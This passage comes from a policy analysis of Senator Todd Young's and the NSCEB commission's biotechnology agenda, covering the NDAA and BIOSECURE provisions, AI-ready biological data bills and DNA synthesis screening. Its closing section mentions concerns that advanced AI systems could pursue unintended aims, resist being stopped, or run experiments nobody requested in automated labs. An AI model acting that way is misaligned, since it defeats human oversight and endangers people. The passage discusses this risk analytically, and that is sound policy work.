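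The largest gains came in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. It included the BIOSECURE Act, which closely follows one of the commission's recommendations. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern," and bars contractors and grant recipients from using them in federally funded work. The White House budget office must name the companies, and officials must rewrite procurement rules. Lawmakers narrowed the act before passage. JD Supra's *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE* describes an earlier Senate version that covered every firm on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, even those with no connection to biotechnology.

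The same law created a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon without a new funding stream, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act*. Khanna told Breaking Defense (2025) that much work remained on matters that belong to other committees. Those matters include most of the commission's expensive ideas.

The commission counted 25 of its 49 recommendations as reflected in law by August 2026, an impressive share for an advisory body. But the count covers provisions that reflect a recommendation "in full or in part," and "in part" can mean very little. For example, the commission asked for $5 billion for a grand research challenge. In section 246 of the 2026 law, Congress asked the Pentagon for a report that would assess, among other things, the benefits of a grand challenge competition, according to *NDAA 2026 Provisions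 of Note*, a list by the Association of American Universities. A provision like that could count as a partial success without funding any research.

The count also gives a new Pentagon briefing as much weight as a ban on Chinese suppliers, and it does not show how much of the $15 billion Congress has provided. It rose from 21 provisions in January 2026 to 26 by June, then did not change over the next two months. The coordination office and the investment fund were still only proposals. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber* (Starks, 2026) reported that another recommendation, to protect biotechnology as critical infrastructure, was the subject of a new bill as late as September.

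Congress had not finished the NDAA for fiscal 2027 at the start of December. The House committee's version would create prizes for biotechnology research. In June the Senate committee approved a measure barring certain companies that work with the Pentagon from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. But many of its other measures, listed in NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), are reviews and briefings. One would have the Pentagon brief Congress on how the United States compares with its rivals in biotechnology, a question Young had treated as settled fourteen months earlier.

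Young has continued to make this case in other Senate roles. On 4 August 2026 he chaired a hearing of the Finance Committee's health subcommittee at which Rozo, the commission's vice chair, was a witness. In his opening statement, published in *Young Chairs Hearing on American Biotechnology Leadership* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), he discussed China's rise alongside antibiotic-resistant infections, which kill more than 35,000 Americans a year, and said the solution to both was "simple: innovation." Yet he had just described companies that went bankrupt while developing new antibiotics. Doctors use new antibiotics sparingly to keep them effective, so even a good one may not earn back its cost, and this would be true even if China had no biotechnology industry.

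In September Young was still asking for a biotechnology leader in the White House who "has the president's ear" (Maddox, 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*). The president could appoint an adviser without waiting for Congress to pass the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, but the next president could abolish the post just as easily.

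## What Young and the commission say about artificial intelligence and biology

Much of the urgency in Young's case for biotechnology comes from artificial intelligence. In its interim report, NSCEB uses "bioconvergence" to mean the combination of biotechnology with other technologies, such as AI, robotics and quantum computing. Young uses the word more narrowly. Asked in *There’s a real urgency to be ready when that bioconvergence happens* (Galvin, 2025) what a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology would look like, he called it "the so-called bioconvergence between artificial intelligence and biotech." The commission's staff call that pairing AIxBio, which covers both the use of AI in biotechnology and the risks that come with it.

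Young and the commission often don't distinguish between three claims: that AI speeds up biotechnology, that biotechnology can help AI, and that AI makes biology easier to misuse. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### Faster discovery

The best evidence that AI speeds up biology is protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, cheaply, but finding the shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Scientists know the sequences of billions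 of proteins, so AlphaFold can predict shapes for many that no one has worked out by experiment.

In January 2024 the commission's staff published four white papers on artificial intelligence and biology, or "AIxBio", which the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024) reprints. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, and a chemist who knows the protein's shape can look for molecules that fit. The staff describe software that screens millions of compounds for possible drugs, and a model called ProGen that designs proteins unknown in nature.

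Young told Galvin that AI "could lead to decades of biotechnology breakthroughs in mere years." That is plausible for discoveries made on a computer or in an automated laboratory. But a new medicine also has to be tested in people, and AI cannot shorten the time patients' bodies take to respond to treatment.

Young also gives AI credit for older inventions. In the April 2025 testimony, he said that "thanks to breakthroughs in artificial intelligence" people can now reprogram the building blocks of biology. But Genentech's scientists reprogrammed bacteria in 1978, and CRISPR did not come from AI either. AI mostly helps researchers decide which changes to make.

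The "ChatGPT moment" is harder to assess because neither the staff nor the commissioners gave a test for recognizing it. The staff wrote in January 2024 that it was likely in the near future, and the commissioners wrote in April 2025 that it had not yet come, but one could argue that AlphaFold was already such a moment. Young feared that China would have a "DeepSeek moment" instead, referring to the Chinese company that released a powerful, cheap AI model in January 2025. But DeepSeek let anyone download that model, so American companies could use it too. A Chinese laboratory that kept its breakthrough secret would be a better example of what Young feared.

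### The AI-generated drug

Young told Congress in April 2025 that China had created "the first fully AI-generated prescription drug" that year. He did not name the drug, but the most likely candidate is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule.

If Young meant rentosertib, most of the claim is wrong. Doctors could not prescribe it because no regulator had approved it. Insilico did not give it to the first patient in a large, late-stage (Phase 3) trial until September 2026, and the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things went well. The drug was also not new in 2025. Insilico had been testing it in people for about three years, and the commission's staff had written in January 2024 that AI-designed drugs from several companies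 were in clinical trials. "Fully" is also too strong, since chemists still had to make and test the molecules the software proposed.

Young's reference to China also needs some qualification. Insilico started in Baltimore and later moved its headquarters to Hong Kong, but it did much of the laboratory work and the mid-stage trial in mainland China. It would have been accurate to say that a company with extensive operations in China was ahead in testing AI-designed drugs, and this would have supported Young's argument nearly as well.

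### What biology could do for AI

DNA data storage is the main example of biotechnology helping AI. DNA has four chemical letters, so each letter can stand for two binary digits. One machine writes a file as a set of DNA strands, and another reads it back. Young describes all the world's data fitting in a container the size of a school bus, which is reasonable in terms of density. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported a method that could store 215 million gigabytes in a gram of DNA. At that density, a tonne would hold roughly as much data as the world creates in a year.

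Young added that this capability "would make our domestic companies unbeatable," but that does not follow. Writing data to DNA is slow and expensive, and retrieving a file can take hours. A company training an AI model needs its data immediately and repeatedly, so DNA is better suited to archives that people rarely open.

The interim report also lists neuromorphic computing, in which engineers design chips that imitate brain cells. Better data about brains might help these engineers, but this is a hope for research and is little evidence of who will lead in AI over the next few years.

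### Why the commission wants better data

AI models for biology learn from biological data much as chatbots learn from text. A month after the final report came out, Young told CBN News' *Alarm Sounded* that AI-ready data was "the currency of the realm for national security purposes." In June 2026, he called such data "a strategic national resource," according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026).

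The United States has a lot of biological data, but laboratories and agencies record it in different ways. For example, two laboratories might measure how fast the same engineered yeast grows, but one records the temperature in a column headed "T" and the other leaves it in a notebook. A scientist can call and ask, but nobody can do that for the thousands of datasets used to train a model. NSCEB's staff paper *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data* (2024) warned that generating more data might not be enough without common standards.

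The final report's section on data, NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to define "AI-ready." At a minimum, the commissioners want such data to:

- work with the proposed Web of Biological Data
- be available to other software within a year of collection
- carry machine-readable descriptions, so that others can reuse them
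- allow researchers to put them on a common scale with other datasets
- include the experiment's controls and all its outputs
- be available in raw form

The Web of Biological Data would be a single point of entry to this material. A Department of Energy laboratory would run it, starting with data from federally funded research. It would host some new datasets, connect to others stored elsewhere, and provide tools for analyzing them. The commissioners write that it might now take a researcher months to answer one question, even if the information exists.

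AlphaFold supports this part of the argument well. Its developers could train it because scientists had spent decades putting protein structures into a public archive in a common format. But the archive was open to the whole world, and AlphaFold, its most famous use, came from a laboratory in London. If the United States had guarded those structures as a strategic resource, AlphaFold might have come later or not at all.

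The commission wants to guard data because China uses other countries' public data while closing off its own. In its 2026 comparison of the two countries, NSCEB cites an estimate that up to 80 percent of Chinese life science research depends on American datasets. It also notes that China is building its own network in light of American restrictions. Those restrictions may slow Chinese researchers temporarily, but they also give China a reason to stop depending on the United States. Data also differ from oil or gallium because a Chinese scientist can copy a plant genome without using it up. The case for restricting access is therefore strongest for data that could be used to hurt someone, such as medical records, and weak for most other data.

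### The 2026 bills

Congress has three bills that closely follow the commission's recommendations on data.

Young leads the Web of Biological Data Act in the Senate, with Padilla among the co-sponsors. According to NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), the energy secretary would have one year to submit a plan, two years to choose a laboratory and start a pilot, and five years to finish the system. It would cost $340 million over the first three years and $80 million a year after that. That is $500 million over five years, compared with the $700 million the commission had proposed.

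Khanna introduced the House version of the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership*, Obernolte said that the lack of common standards "puts us at risk of falling behind competitors like China." The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would give NIST two years to produce definitions and standards for data from certain federally funded research. NIST would have to test them on real datasets and ensure that they did not require more money or expertise than researchers had. This would sensibly protect small laboratories, which might otherwise have to spend their grants on formatting data.

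The same bill would have NIST set up a public database as "a single point of access" for the AI-ready datasets that agencies choose to publish. Young's bill would also have the Department of Energy build a single point of entry, so the government would end up with two if Congress passed both bills without reconciling them.

America's Living Library Act reflects the commission's proposal to sequence the DNA of plants, animals, fungi and microbes on public land. The commissioners suggested starting with five national parks, then adding 20 more, and then other federal land. A heat-loving bacterium collected earlier from a Yellowstone hot spring supplied the enzyme that made a standard method of copying DNA practical. But the program's value is hard to estimate, because nobody can predict which park has the next such organism.

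Sponsors introduced the standards and sequencing bills in March 2026 and the Web of Biological Data Act on 11 June. In its August newsletter, NSCEB reported that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had endorsed all three. Both companies build AI models for biology, so they would benefit from the data. In August, AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), which tracks the House version, listed no action after the bill's introduction. The bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

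Other parts of the program have advanced without these bills. The fiscal 2026 NDAA included a provision on preparing biological data for AI, but only for the Pentagon. President Trump's executive order on the Genesis Mission, an effort to build an AI platform for science at the Department of Energy, has a related provision. Hujber sees the commission's report as one apparent source of the administration's thinking. The National Science Foundation's *WOBD*, a working project with the same name and aim, lets researchers search across datasets from different institutions. The foundation has also announced $400 million for a network of automated "cloud labs" that researchers can use remotely, another of the commission's recommendations. These projects make the legislation look less urgent, but a future administration could drop them more easily than a program set up by law.

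### Access, privacy and security

Giving AI models access to more data will help scientists, but also anyone who wants to misuse the data. Even without a name attached, a human genome can identify the donor and reveal things about relatives, and the donor cannot replace it if it leaks.

Young said in June 2026 that the Web of Biological Data Act would preserve "existing privacy protections." In the interim report, the commissioners said they planned to examine whether HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health records, was sufficient. HIPAA generally does not cover companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers, so preserving the existing rules would leave this gap in place.

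Some data are also sensitive because they could be misused. Research on what makes a virus spread could help scientists design a vaccine or help someone make the virus worse. In a memo, the engineering biology research consortium EBRC (2026) calls for a federal system of managed access, in which safeguards depend on the risk. The commission takes a similar approach. It wants weaker controls on plant genomes than on medical records, but leaves many of the details to be decided later.

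A single point of entry makes the data easier for both researchers and thieves to reach, although the datasets need not all be stored in one place. The bill would require regular outside assessments of cybersecurity. It is harder to protect against an approved user who takes the data and trains a dangerous model elsewhere.

### Safeguards against misuse

In January 2024 the commission's staff wrote that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they added little to what was already on the internet and could not give anyone hands-on laboratory training. The staff were more concerned about experts using biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data. At the time, these tools required skill in both biology and computing, and the staff described a chatbot that could help amateurs use them as "still far from a reality."

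That assessment is now badly out of date. AI agents routinely operate specialized software for their users, so a lack of computing skill is a much smaller barrier than it was. Laboratory work is still difficult, but policy should not be based on what chatbots could do in 2024.

The commission's most developed ideas are about screening DNA orders. NSCEB's staff paper *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) pointed out that the government and an industry group had published different guidance on screening, and that both sets were voluntary. NSCEB's staff paper *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) suggested a reporting system and federal research on better screening. Screening is attractive because, regardless of which AI model someone used, if any, they usually have to get DNA from somewhere to turn a design into a physical organism.

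The final report's section on misuse, NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, suggests a new body in the Commerce Department that would enforce screening, take over other safety rules, fund research and work with other countries on standards. The body could also support the use of machine learning to judge whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is dangerous, which would help with designs that match no known pathogen.

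The commissioners propose much less on safeguards for AI models themselves. In 2024, the staff suggested that NIST oversee an independent group to assess models' biological risks, and that developers and journals agree on when to publish potentially harmful code. Neither idea appears in the final report's section on misuse.

The commission put more work into acceleration than into preventing misuse. It made four recommendations on data, with agencies, phases and timetables, and only one on misuse. It did say that Congress "must" act on misuse, as it did for the Web of Biological Data, while it used "should" for the other three data proposals. But a broad request to make research safe is much easier to satisfy on paper than a request for a particular database.

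Several biosecurity assessments in 2026 recommend further measures. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue for mandatory screening and cite a British analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That ratio depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, but screening costs little compared with the enormous losses an attack could cause.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) builds on the commission's idea of a single body and argues that piecemeal reform will not work. It treats the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act as a first step, because the Senate bill would require the White House to plan how to consolidate the scattered rules. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) goes further on AI. It makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models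 and biological AI tools, and discusses who should be liable when a model contributes to biological harm.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards for AI are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. Such triggers would address the commission's objection that moratoriums force innovators to stop unexpectedly and lose time, money and public trust. A pause would be much less of a surprise if the government announced in advance which test results would require one.

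Young's own answer to misuse relies heavily on American leadership. He told Galvin that if American companies gained market share, the country would have the leverage to set safety standards that fit its values. He has a point, since foreign customers often adopt the rules of the firms they buy from. But the United States led biotechnology for decades without making even its own screening standards mandatory, and they were still voluntary in February 2025.

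### Loss of control

In the April 2025 testimony, the interview with Galvin and the June 2026 statement on biological data, Young warns of Chinese leadership, dependence on China and deliberate attacks. Some researchers also worry that advanced AI systems could pursue aims their developers never intended and resist attempts to stop them, but Young does not raise this danger in those sources. In September 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reported that Young had warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids. This concern extends beyond biotechnology but is still mainly about misuse.

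The commissioners come closest to the subject when they mention the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments. Its signatories asked, among other things, whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. The commissioners quote the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" but do not discuss those risks. They use the letter as an example of what happens when government reacts too slowly.

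A commission on biotechnology can reasonably leave most of this problem to others. Automated laboratories are an exception, because the commission wants more of them and its staff have praised robots that make DNA and proteins autonomously. Screening customers and their orders would help if a person asked such a laboratory for something dangerous. It would help less if an AI system with legitimate access ran experiments nobody had requested, so the laboratories would also need to limit what the system could do without a person's approval.
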